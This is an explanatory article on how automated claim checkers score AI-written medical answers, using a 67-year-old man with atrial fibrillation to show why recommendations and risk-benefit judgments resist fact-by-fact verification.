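# Verifying Clinical Recommendations and Risk-Benefit Judgments in AI Medical Answers

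## What is being checked when an AI gives medical advice?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer medical questions from patients, clinicians, and people curious about their health. A typical answer mixes information with advice. It may explain what a drug does and how often a side effect occurs, then recommend the drug or call one treatment better than another. Errors in the advice matter at least as much as errors in the information. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fluent but unsupported recommendation can influence patients' decisions about their care, and it regards automated fact-checking of medical answers as a safety requirement.

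### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual automated check is decompose-and-verify. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single statement that a reader can understand alone. For example, "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug that can irritate the stomach" becomes "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug" and "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." Then a checker, usually another language model, compares each claim with a source and marks it as supported or not. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the fraction of its claims that are supported, so an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8.

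That number depends on the checker's source. Huang and colleagues tried a language model's stored knowledge, a doctor's original reply to the same question, and a searchable library of medical abstracts and textbooks, and the scores varied significantly with the source. An average also gives every claim the same weight. The 276 answers that Iqbal and colleagues used contain 5,755 atomic claims, about 21 per answer, so an answer of that length with a single dangerous error would still score 0.95.

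Demand for such checks is strong despite these weaknesses, because the alternative is to have doctors read the answers. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but add that it is hard to scale and may not end in consensus. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, describe physician grading as slow and expensive. In the collection of past gradings they assembled, only eleven physicians produced all 9,217 scores across seven published studies. Agreement between physicians was 95% on one set of cases about managing patients but only 67% on a set of diagnostic cases. No one has settled whether the graders should be average or leading physicians, or whether they should be generalists or specialists.

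Checking medical advice has recently become harder because the models have caught up with the people who would judge them. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI systems with physicians. In all eight, the AI scored higher than physicians working without it. Two of the studies bear directly on advice. Liévin and colleagues tested 21 primary care physicians and a Google model on 100 scenarios with patient actors. The physicians' plan for the first visit was appropriate in 72% of cases, compared with 95% for the model. Brodeur and colleagues reported that physicians scored 34% and an OpenAI model scored 89% on reasoning about how to manage patients. Most of the eight studies used simulated or tidied-up cases, and the physicians in Liévin's study had to use an unfamiliar text chat, so the results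 do not establish that the models are safe or effective in real care. However, the developers have since replaced the tested models with stronger ones.

These results mean that if a clinician does worse than the model at the task under review, the clinician's disagreement does not show that the model is wrong. Comparing claims with a source only partly avoids this problem, though avoiding it is a good part of the method's appeal. Buckley and colleagues record that physicians graded the answers in at least three of the eight studies, so the evidence that models outperform physicians itself rests on physicians' judgment.

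### One patient, four sentences

Take a man of 67 who has atrial fibrillation and, apart from his age, no other risk factor for stroke. He asks an AI system what he should do, and the answer contains four sentences:

- (A) "You should start apixaban."
- (B) "The benefits of anticoagulation outweigh the bleeding risk."
- (C) "Your CHA2DS2-VASc score is 1."
- (D) "It is reasonable to defer catheter ablation."

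Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heartbeat. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026) puts the lifetime risk of developing it above one in four. Blood clots can form in the chambers of the heart, and a clot that enters the bloodstream can cause a stroke, according to *Treatment*, a patient page from the HSE, Ireland's health service. The condition raises the risk of stroke about fivefold.

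Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, make clots less likely, and in atrial fibrillation they prevent roughly two thirds of strokes. Their most common adverse event is bleeding, which is most dangerous inside the skull. Apixaban is one of the newer anticoagulants, which doctors now generally prefer to the older drug warfarin, partly because they cause fewer bleeds inside the skull. A patient who follows Sentence A would be starting long-term treatment. Johner and Gencer note that the current recommendation is to continue anticoagulation for life, and MedlinePlus' *Apixaban*, a US government page on the drug, carries a warning that patients have a higher risk of stroke after they stop taking it.

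CHA2DS2-VASc (pronounced "chads-vasc") is a risk score that uses points to sort patients with atrial fibrillation by their chance of a stroke. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, blood vessel disease and female sex add one point each, and an earlier stroke adds two. Age adds one point from 65 to 74 and two points from 75 onwards. The man in the example has a total of one point, because he is 67.

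In catheter ablation, a doctor passes thin wires through a vein in the groin into the heart and uses electrical energy to interrupt the circuits that disturb its rhythm. Whether it is wise to defer the procedure is unsettled. The HSE page presents ablation as an option if medicine has not been effective, while Cardiology Magazine (2024), a publication of the American College of Cardiology, describes it as the preferred treatment for many groups of patients.

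Sentence A is a close call too. Anticoagulation has a well-established net benefit in patients at high risk, but this man's score of 1 corresponds to an intermediate stroke risk of around 1% to 2% a year. Johner and Gencer say anticoagulation begins to do more good than harm in that same range. The 2023 American guideline rates anticoagulation as "reasonable" for men with a score of 1, one grade higher than in 2019, according to Cardiology Magazine.

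### Facts, advice and weighings

Sentence C is a factual statement, and it has only one right answer for a given version of the score and a given set of patient data. A program can check it by adding up the points in the table for the man's age, sex and medical history. If his doctors have missed a case of diabetes, the total will be wrong, because his true score is 2. Definitions also change. European guidelines now use a version of the score that leaves out the point for female sex, so a 67-year-old woman with no other risk factor scores 2 on the older version and 1 on the newer.

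Sentence A is a prescriptive statement, meaning an instruction to do or not do something. So is sentence D, despite its milder wording. The word "reasonable" rates the choice, but in practice the sentence means that the man should not have the procedure yet. Sentence B is an evaluative statement, meaning one that weighs or rates an option. It is the obvious reason for A but contains no instruction. A man may accept B's comparison of stroke protection with bleeding risk and still refuse apixaban because he does not want to take a drug for the rest of his life. Prescriptive and evaluative statements together make up what doctors would call clinical judgment.

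Decompose-and-verify was developed on factual text. Huang and colleagues observe that researchers have tested such checkers almost exclusively on biographies, which contain sentences like "Michael Collins was a pilot". Medical answers also contain suggestions ("I recommend you take ibuprofen"), conditions and commands. A library of medical texts can contain the statement that apixaban lowers the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. It contains nothing about a particular patient, so a person or program has to infer from the general statement what applies to that patient.

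Iqbal and colleagues measured how often that step makes a difference. Their annotators labelled 2,524 short passages from medical answers twice, first for whether each was correct as a general medical statement and then for whether it was correct for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differed for 124 passages, or 4.9%. The annotators marked 13.6% of passages as false in general and 10.5% as false in context. Together, these figures imply that passages that were wrong in general but right for the case outnumbered the reverse by roughly four to one. A checker that knows only the general rule would therefore reject some good advice as well as let some bad advice through.

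The question about the individual patient was also harder. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.66 for the general label and 0.47 for the patient-specific one. Their background was in biomedical language processing rather than patient care, but they could see physicians' verdicts on the underlying claims as they worked.

### Uncertain facts and judgments

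Better evidence could one day make only part of A, B and D as easy to check as C. The man's risk of a stroke without treatment is a fact, though a poorly known one. Johner and Gencer note that the risk attached to a given score varies substantially between the patient groups researchers have followed. The benefit of the newer drugs at his level of risk is also uncertain. According to *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation*, no trial has compared them with a placebo specifically in patients at low to intermediate risk, so doctors have to extrapolate from other studies. A large enough trial could fill that gap, and a checker could then look up the numbers.

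The numbers would still not settle sentence B. A related group of patients, for whom trials do exist, shows why. These patients have atrial fibrillation without symptoms, which doctors discover only because an implanted heart device records the rhythm. Johner and Gencer cite a combined analysis of two randomised trials in these patients. For every 1,000 patients who took an anticoagulant for a year, there were three fewer strokes from clots and seven more major bleeds. Both figures have wide margins of error, but even exact figures would not determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

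The drug causes seven major bleeds for every three strokes it prevents, but the two events are not equally bad. Strokes from atrial fibrillation tend to leave more permanent disability than other strokes do, whereas a patient may recover fully from a major bleed. The benefit and harm cancel out if one stroke is as bad as 7/3, or about 2.3, major bleeds, so people should favour the drug only if they think a stroke is worse than that. A larger trial would make the three and the seven more precise, but it would not settle how many bleeds a stroke is worth. Researchers can find out how patients compare the two, but somebody must still decide whose answers should count for the man who is asking. Johner and Gencer conclude that treatment may be reasonable for selected patients, based on a decision shared by doctor and patient.

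More data may settle an uncertain fact, but a judgment also requires weighing the outcomes.

Weighing strokes against bleeds matters more for some patients than for others. When a treatment prevents many strokes and causes few bleeds, almost any sensible weighting gives the same result, so a checker can treat the judgment like a fact for practical purposes. The 67-year-old man's risk is uncertain and lies in the range where the weighting can change the decision. If a checker marks "You should start apixaban" as unsupported in his case, the model may have made a mistake, but it is just as possible that the evidence doesn't settle whether he should take it.

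To judge sentences A, B and D, a checker therefore needs a standard as well as facts, and there are three possible standards. The first is a clinical guideline, which is advice that a panel of specialists has written for whole classes of patients. The second is a calculation that gives each possible outcome a weight, multiplies the weight by the chance of that outcome, and compares the totals with and without treatment. The third is the opinion of one or more experts who have considered the case itself, alone or as a panel.

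## What do existing claim checkers do with advice?

Most claim checkers apply none of these three standards and handle advice more simply. Some test it as written, as if it were a fact. Others leave it out as unverifiable, or rewrite it as a general statement and test that. The choice greatly affects the result. When Huang and colleagues ran the same 300 medical answers through several checkers, the average score ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on how the checker split the answers and what it compared the claims with.

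### Checking advice as it stands

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method from which most current decompose-and-verify checkers derive. It scores an answer by the fraction of its claims that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues stated that this score assumes that whether the source supports a claim is "undebatable", that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because biographies are objective and specific. They warned that it does not suit facts that are "nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

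Medical advice breaks all three assumptions. Doctors can disagree about whether a general statement on anticoagulants supports "You should start apixaban" for a particular man. A wrong instruction can do far more harm than a wrong date. Medical sources also conflict. For example, the Irish health service's page and the American cardiologists' magazine conflict on ablation. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates the assumptions unchanged.

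SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE's developers kept FActScore's splitting instructions almost word for word. They added a step to clear up vague references and another to decide whether a claim is worth checking. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) notes that the splitting instructions do not cover sentences that contain no factual claim. *VERISCORE* reports that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim.

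On medical answers, this approach produces claims such as "They may recommend that you see a specialist", and a second model labels each one true or false. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge claims from its own knowledge and to answer "False" whenever it could not verify one, so "False" covered both bad advice and advice that nobody could look up. FActScore's average in that test was 32%, though badly split fragments and remarks like "I spoke to your doctor" also lowered it.

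Other checkers also blur the distinction between contradicted and undecided claims. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from general-interest texts with search results. The results contradicted nine claims and left 135 undecided, but their checker labels both groups "unsupported".

Checking advice as it stands can still catch a real error. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to Chinese medical questions. One claim was that there are usually no strict restrictions on sexual activity while recovering from an abortion. The web text found by the search recommended avoiding intercourse for at least a month, so the annotators labelled the claim "refuted". A patient would want to know about that conflict, but the annotators were comparing one recommendation with another, and their verdict is only as reliable as the page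 the search found.

### Leaving advice out

Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything and then penalise an answer for content that no source could confirm. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe "a single event or state" in the real world. Its instructions to the model exclude opinions, hypotheticals and "suggestions, advice, instructions". If a sentence contains only such content, the model writes "No verifiable claim."

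Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But they were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so leaving out advice counted in VeriScore's favour.

Metropolitansky and Larson, both at Microsoft, built a similar filter into their extractor, Claimify. They define a fact as something that can be "objectively verified as true or false". A model keeps each sentence, drops it or cuts it down to its verifiable part. Claimify would probably cut "You should start apixaban, because anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of strokes" down to the clause about strokes, removing the advice and keeping the reason. Metropolitansky and Larson also grade extractors partly on whether they leave out unverifiable content, so one that kept the advice would score lower.

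People do not easily agree on which sentences contain a factual claim. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences this way. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

The filter is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore and keeps its definition of a verifiable claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run on GPT-5, as its main measure of factual accuracy. A stronger model does not solve the problem, because the instructions it is given exclude advice.

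Medical checkers also filter out advice. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) built a checker for mental health chatbots. Their instructions for extracting factual claims list "general advice, subjective opinions" among the things to ignore. In one of their examples, a user reports thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot replies that it is important to talk to someone trusted, perhaps a friend or relative. Hussain and colleagues classify the reply as a serious omission because it mentions neither a crisis line nor emergency services. But the claim extractor would find nothing to check, because the whole reply is general advice. Other parts of the system have to catch the problem by rating each answer from 1 to 10 for omissions and for professional appropriateness.

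Chen and colleagues' pipeline drops advice even though it isn't instructed to. In their worked example, a user asks about the symptoms of liver disease because the user's father is tired, has lost weight and looks yellowish. The answer lists eleven symptoms, says the father may have liver disease, and recommends taking him to hospital as soon as possible for blood tests and an ultrasound scan. In the first step, a model splits the text and removes "any irrelevant background information or extended context". This keeps all eleven symptoms but removes the recommendation and everything else the answer said about the father.

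Human reviewers checked the splitting and extraction steps on 100 questions and found them 100% accurate. If losses like this one are common, the reviewers cannot have counted them as errors. A later step in the pipeline selects the claims worth checking, partly by whether they would influence people's "decisions, behaviors, or beliefs". The advice to go to hospital fits that description better than anything else in the answer, but it never reaches that step.

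### Rewriting advice as a statement of fact

Huang and colleagues thought filters discard too much of a medical answer. They first listed the ways a claim extractor can go wrong.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim recounts an event or offers sympathy | "I spoke to your doctor." |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds to the sentence or distorts it | "The tests are rare", from a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare" |
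| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the "if" |
| Incorrectly structured | The claim is not a plain statement | "Keep the splint on." |
| Context-dependent | The claim refers to something unnamed | "If you stop doing these exercises, they won't be effective" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another with a small change | "Quick weight loss is not healthy" next to "Quick weight loss is never healthy" |
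| Omitted | Important information appears in no claim | An answer with medical content yields no claims |

MedScore treats a command as a faulty claim and rewrites it as a statement of the form "doing something is helpful for some conditions". Its instructions also call for removing phrases such as "I recommend", to leave "the core information that can be verified", and for replacing overly specific references, such as "your partner", with general ones, such as "People in some conditions".

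The sample rewrites in the instructions show how this changes the advice. In one, a doctor "may recommend" a specialist if the tests are rare, and the claim becomes "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful," which is firmer than the original. In another, the doctor advises a patient who is sore after an operation to become active again gradually. One of the resulting claims is "People with soreness should start with small steps," which leaves out the operation and, despite the rule, keeps the word "should."

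Some rewrites from the experiments lose more of the original meaning. One person recommended treating a fever by bathing in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol in it. MedScore produced the claim "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water", which is true but leaves out whether it is safe to bathe in the mixture. Another person mentioned laxatives as a way to lose weight but added "however do not recommend". MedScore turned this into "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss." A separate claim kept the point that quick weight loss is unhealthy, but the warning about laxatives was lost.

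Huang and colleagues compared MedScore with FActScore, VeriScore, and MedScore followed by Core, a 2024 filter that removes duplicate claims and claims unfaithful to the original sentence. They used 300 replies from verified doctors on Reddit, which a language model had made friendlier without changing the recommendations, and 10,067 answers from ordinary users on Yahoo.

| | FActScore | MedScore | MedScore with Core | VeriScore |
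|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer, Reddit set | 28.6 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims, Reddit set | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Claims per answer, Yahoo set | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Answers with no claims, Yahoo set | 0% | 10.1% | 27.2% | 53.7% |
| Valid claims, three Reddit answers | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 19 of 26 | 9 of 10 |

The last row comes from an audit in which two of the authors judged every claim from three answers, with an agreement score of 0.68. The audit gives good reason to think that FActScore splits medical text badly, since four fifths of the claims it produced had some defect. The audit is too small to rank the other methods, because one different verdict would move VeriScore's result by ten percentage points. Core removed 13 of MedScore's 39 claims, and nine of the 13 were valid, which fits Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Core removes good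 and bad claims alike.

A "valid" claim here is one that is well formed and faithful to the sentence it came from, even if the advice is medically wrong. None of the seven errors specifically covers a change in how firmly the advice is worded, so "seeing a specialist is helpful" could pass as a valid version of "they may recommend that you see a specialist".

The Yahoo comparison also depends on what counts as verifiable. Huang and colleagues measured what share of each method's claims came from passages with verifiable content, then applied a penalty when a method extracted nothing from an answer that contained some. The penalty cut VeriScore's figure from 82% to 47% and MedScore's only from 65% to 63%. Huang and colleagues count suggestions as verifiable, but Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to exclude them, so part of its drop reflects a disagreement about what a checker should cover.

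### How each treatment moves the score

A checker that ignores advice can give an answer a higher score without the answer being better. Suppose an answer contains six facts and four pieces of advice, and the source supports five of the facts and one piece of advice. Counting all ten claims, the score is 6/10, or 0.60. Ignoring the advice removes one supported claim and three unsupported ones, which raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83.

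Dropping claims raises the score whenever the source supports a smaller share of them than of the whole answer. This will often happen with advice to one patient, because medical libraries describe groups of patients. But if the source had supported all four pieces of advice, dropping them would have lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.83.

Huang and colleagues' results for the Reddit set show how much the score also depends on what the claims are compared with.

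| Compared with | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| A medical language model's own knowledge | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| The doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| A library of medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |

Huang and colleagues attribute VeriScore's slight lead over MedScore to its smaller denominators. That can only be part of the explanation, because MedScore leads on the Yahoo answers, by 82% to 78% with GPT-4o and by 61% to 56% with the library.

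MedScore's score for identical claims ranges from 63% to 95%, depending on which of four sources is used to check them. The medical model accepted most claims, including badly formed ones. The doctor's reply is the only source that addresses the actual patient, but the answers were rewrites of that reply, so a high score shows only that the rewriting was faithful. Checking against the library can fail a true claim because the library has no relevant passage, or wrongly pass a claim so general that it matches many passages. Rewriting advice as a statement about "people in some conditions" makes the second error more likely.

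These averages also exclude the answers that yielded no claims, which for VeriScore were 44 of the 300. An answer made up entirely of bad advice could therefore be excluded without lowering the average.

VeriScore's original formula offers some protection against empty answers. It combines P, the supported share of the claims, with a second term for completeness:

R = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

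final score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the median number of claims that the extractor finds across all the tested models' answers to the same kind of question. An answer with fewer than K supported facts loses points, and one with none scores zero. The extractor removes advice from every answer before K is calculated. If K is 4, an answer with four supported facts and no unsupported ones gets full marks, whatever it tells the patient to do.

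### The four sentences under each treatment

The table applies the written rules to the answer for the 67-year-old man. A real model might deviate from them.

| Sentence | Leave advice out | Rewrite it | Check it as it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) "You should start apixaban." | Dropped | "Apixaban is used for atrial fibrillation": supported | Probably unsupported, since no source discusses this man |
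| (B) "The benefits of anticoagulation outweigh the bleeding risk." | Kept as a statement or dropped as an opinion | Already a statement, so unchanged | Depends on whether the search finds text about high-risk patients |
| (C) "Your CHA2DS2-VASc score is 1." | Probably dropped, since no public source gives his score | "A man of 67 with no other risk factor scores 1": supported | Probably unsupported, though correct |
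| (D) "It is reasonable to defer catheter ablation." | Dropped | "Deferring ablation is reasonable for some patients": supported | Depends on which source the search finds |

The same answer could therefore receive no score, a perfect score or a score close to zero. Sentence C states a plain fact but scores poorly, because checking it requires a calculation from the man's records and these checkers only look things up. A filter for advice can miss sentence B because it is worded as a fact. A checker that finds a passage about high-risk patients may then mark sentence B as supported, even though this man's risk is much lower.

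The rewrite of sentence A gets the best result but loses the most information. First, it omits the patient. "Apixaban is used for atrial fibrillation" is true even if the person asking should not take the drug. Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing for this kind of loss by restoring the missing context and checking whether the verdict changes. Here it does, because the evidence clearly supports the general statement but does not settle the case of a man with a score of 1.

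Reducing advice to a claim also removes the strength of the recommendation. "You must start apixaban today", "You should start apixaban" and "You could consider apixaban" all become the same claim, so the checker cannot detect whether the answer was too firm or too weak.

The rewrite also leaves out the comparison with alternatives. Recommending apixaban means preferring it to warfarin, the other newer anticoagulants, and no anticoagulant for now. "Warfarin is used for atrial fibrillation" is equally true, and so is "Some patients with a score of 1 take no anticoagulant." A checker could therefore give full marks to three answers that offer this man incompatible advice.

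A more careful rewrite could keep the patient's details. MedScore instructs the model to preserve conditions, so it might produce "Starting apixaban is helpful for men of 67 with atrial fibrillation and no other risk factor for stroke." That is much closer to what the answer told him. But the benefit of the newer anticoagulants at his level of risk is uncertain, so the checker cannot settle this claim from the library, just as it could not settle the original sentence.

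## How far can a recommendation be broken into checkable premises?

If a checker reduces "You should start apixaban" to one claim, that claim either leaves out the patient's details or can't be settled from published literature. The checker can instead write out the reasons behind the advice and check each one. Researchers who model medical decisions as arguments have worked out what those reasons need to include.

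### The argument behind sentence A

*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a template with three premises: a fact about the patient, a goal, and the statement that a decision promotes that goal. The conclusion is that the decision deserves consideration. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) uses a stricter template, developed with a medical expert, for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Under this template, a treatment must do the patient more good than harm and be at least as good as every alternative it rules out. The template also covers contraindications, features of a patient that make a treatment unsafe.

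Applied to the 67-year-old man, the two templates give roughly the following argument.

| Premise | Where to check it | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He is 67 and has no other risk factor for stroke | His medical record | His age, and that nobody has recorded another risk factor |
| 2. He has atrial fibrillation | The heart tracing in his record | The diagnosis, if the doctor read the tracing correctly |
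| 3. Apixaban would lower his risk of stroke | Trials | The effect in patients at higher risk, from which doctors extrapolate to him |
| 4. He has no contraindication | His record and a drug database | That no recorded condition matches a listed contraindication |
| 5. No other option is better for him | Trials that compare the options | How outcomes differ, but not which mix of outcomes is better |
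| 6. Preventing strokes matters more than the bleeds and the daily tablets | No factual source | Nothing, because this is a weighing |
| Conclusion: he should start apixaban | No factual source | Nothing directly, because this is an instruction |

The diagnosis in premise 2 is the conclusion of an argument. *From Answers to Arguments*, a 2026 paper on diagnostic reasoning, splits a diagnosis into the findings, the medical reasoning that connects them to a disease, and the other diagnoses that might explain the same findings. Premise 2 is still a factual claim, though, because a later test can prove the diagnosis wrong.

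Premise 3 needs a source that covers the whole claim. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 language models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four guidelines and to back each factual claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 supplied such quotes for 98.0% of its claims but fully substantiated only 37.1% of them. Similarly, a quote about anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation generally would not fully support premise 3, because it would not cover a man at this level of risk.

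Premise 4 is hard to check because it asserts an absence. *PRISMA* (Neves, Correa and colleagues, 2026) sorts the statements in official drug documents into types such as indication, contraindication and warning, and includes a type for silence on a clinically relevant question. If a program finds no contraindication, the drug may be safe, or the documents may not address the question.

### Checking the facts about the patient

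Automated checking works best on premise 1. The strongest evidence comes from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that compares text about a patient with that patient's record. A language model splits both the text and the record into short statements. For each statement in the text, the system retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record, and the model labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

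Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, and a majority vote decided the correct label. Other doctors resolved cases where all three disagreed.

| AI-written summaries | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the final label |
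|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement for the version published in *NEJM AI*, and says the system outperformed the clinicians' 88.5%. The preprint makes a similar comparison, 92.7% against 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for atomic claims. On atomic claims alone, the system and the clinicians score almost the same. It is also easier to agree with a majority vote than with one colleague, because the vote removes individual slips. The results therefore support the view that VeriFact matches a typical clinician at this task, but they don't show that it is better.

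The AI-written summaries were also an easy test, since the model wrote them from the same notes that VeriFact searched. On the doctors' summaries, which drew on information missing from those notes, agreement was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. VeriFact treats the record as true, so it can't detect that premise 1 is wrong if the man has undiagnosed diabetes.

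A system can sometimes look up patient facts without a language model reading the record. *DOSSIER: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that turns a claim into a database query and combines the patient's data with a store of general medical knowledge. Checking whether a patient takes a blood thinner requires both, because the record may list only "apixaban" without saying that it is a blood thinner.

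VeriFact excludes advice by design, because Chung and colleagues define a proposition as a statement that must be either true or false. Doctors' summaries contained commands about what to do next, which neither VeriFact nor the clinicians could label. In those summaries, 19.8% of sentences were invalid because they were commands, questions, or vague or incomplete statements. Having a model rewrite the text as atomic claims cut the share to 0.4%. But if the rewriting turns "Start apixaban" into "The plan was to start apixaban", checking it against the record can confirm only that a doctor made the plan.

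### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose the record, the trials and the drug database confirm premises 1 to 4. These premises state facts, but sentence A tells the man what to do. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. No number of purely factual premises implies that anyone ought to do anything, so the argument for sentence A also needs at least one premise that contains a value or a rule.

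*Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) explains that deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, assesses an obligation for validity instead of truth, and that conduct contrary to an obligation counts as a breach. If the man never starts apixaban, he has not followed sentence A, but he has not made it false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that many authors have denied that a logic of norms is possible.

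Programs can apply medical rules once someone supplies them. *MedGuideX* (2026) represents each guideline recommendation as a decision tree, in which tests such as "age ≥ 65" lead to a prescribed action. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) writes if-then rules from the text of guidelines by NICE, the body that produces them for England. A reader can trace each conclusion to the rules that produced it. A checker can then confirm that a recommendation follows from a rule, but the rule already contains a judgment about what clinicians ought to do, and someone still has to justify that judgment.

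A natural reply is that doctor and patient both want to avoid a stroke, so sentence A is short for "If you want to avoid a stroke, start apixaban." That looks like a factual claim about how to achieve a goal.

*A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) shows how much such a claim requires. An action is obligatory for reaching a goal only if three conditions hold:

- The goal is not already met.
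- The action would bring it about.
- No other action that would bring it about leads to a better outcome overall.

Apixaban does not strictly meet the second condition, because it lowers the chance of a stroke but does not eliminate it. At a risk of 1% to 2% a year, 98 or 99 of every 100 men like him would have no stroke in a given year even without treatment. The third condition needs a ranking of whole outcomes, including bleeds and years of taking tablets, which the goal of avoiding a stroke does not provide.

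Choosing a different goal does not solve the problem. If the only goal is to avoid a stroke, the means-end claim is close to factual, but it would also support giving apixaban to a man with a bleeding ulcer. If the goal is to do whatever is best for the man overall, everyone can accept it, but "apixaban is best for him overall" already contains the weighing in premise 6. A shared goal is enough when any sensible weighing would favour the same option, but the benefits and harms are too closely balanced in this man's case.

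### One new fact can reverse the advice

Now change one detail. Surgeons have replaced one of the man's heart valves with a mechanical one, and he gets this answer:

- You have atrial fibrillation.
- Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke about fivefold.
- Anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of strokes in atrial fibrillation.
- Apixaban is an anticoagulant.
- Apixaban causes fewer bleeds inside the skull than warfarin.
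- You should start apixaban.

The first five statements are true, at least as general medical statements and facts about the man, but the advice is wrong and could kill him. Clots form easily on mechanical valves, and doctors prescribe warfarin for these patients because apixaban is less effective at preventing those clots. A checker that drops advice would score the answer 5/5, and one that rewrites the last line as "Apixaban is used for atrial fibrillation" would score it 6/6. Checking the six claims against the man's record would not catch the error either, because none of them mentions a valve.

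General-purpose checkers have a similar weakness. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested them on misleading stories made entirely of true statements in a deceptive order. The checkers scored below 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

Medical advice is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it even when every earlier premise remains true. In mathematics, by contrast, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed. *TRACE* (2026) draws on a catalogue of about sixty everyday patterns of argument, each with questions for testing where it can fail. An argument that fits a pattern supports its conclusion provisionally but does not prove it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes the equivalent for rules, where a program must also consider and rebut every rule for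 the opposite conclusion before reaching its own. A checker therefore needs to examine the reasons against apixaban as well as the reasons for it.

*Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) describes two rules that conflict for a patient with bleeding in the stomach and gut. One recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a group that includes aspirin, and the other advises against aspirin because it increases such bleeding. Čyras and Oliveira suggest ibuprofen instead, but it can also cause stomach bleeding, a risk that neither rule includes. If aspirin is the only drug available, their system can use the same medical facts to support either giving it, because the patient wants medication, or withholding it, because the doctor prioritises avoiding bleeding.

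Dejl and colleagues put numbers on this kind of conflict. In one version of their system, a recommendation starts at 0.5, and a language model gives each argument for or against it a strength between 0 and 1. Arguments on the same side combine into one total:

total = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)...

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (total for − total against)

Suppose stroke prevention supports apixaban with a strength of 0.8 and bleeding counts against it with a strength of 0.4. Apixaban then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. Adding the mechanical valve as an objection of strength 0.95 raises the total against to 1 − (0.6 × 0.05) = 0.97, and the score falls to about 0.42. The new fact correctly reverses the recommendation. But a score of 0.42 would still match "maybe recommended" in Dejl and colleagues' tests, which accepted anything from 0.25 to 0.75, while a doctor would rule apixaban out.

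The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% for the same language model without the argument structure. Other versions, including some with a different model, matched as few as 44%. Writing out the argument therefore improved accuracy only slightly. Its main advantage is that a doctor can find a faulty argument and correct it for every later patient to whom it applies. A language model still does the weighing, by estimating how strong each argument is.

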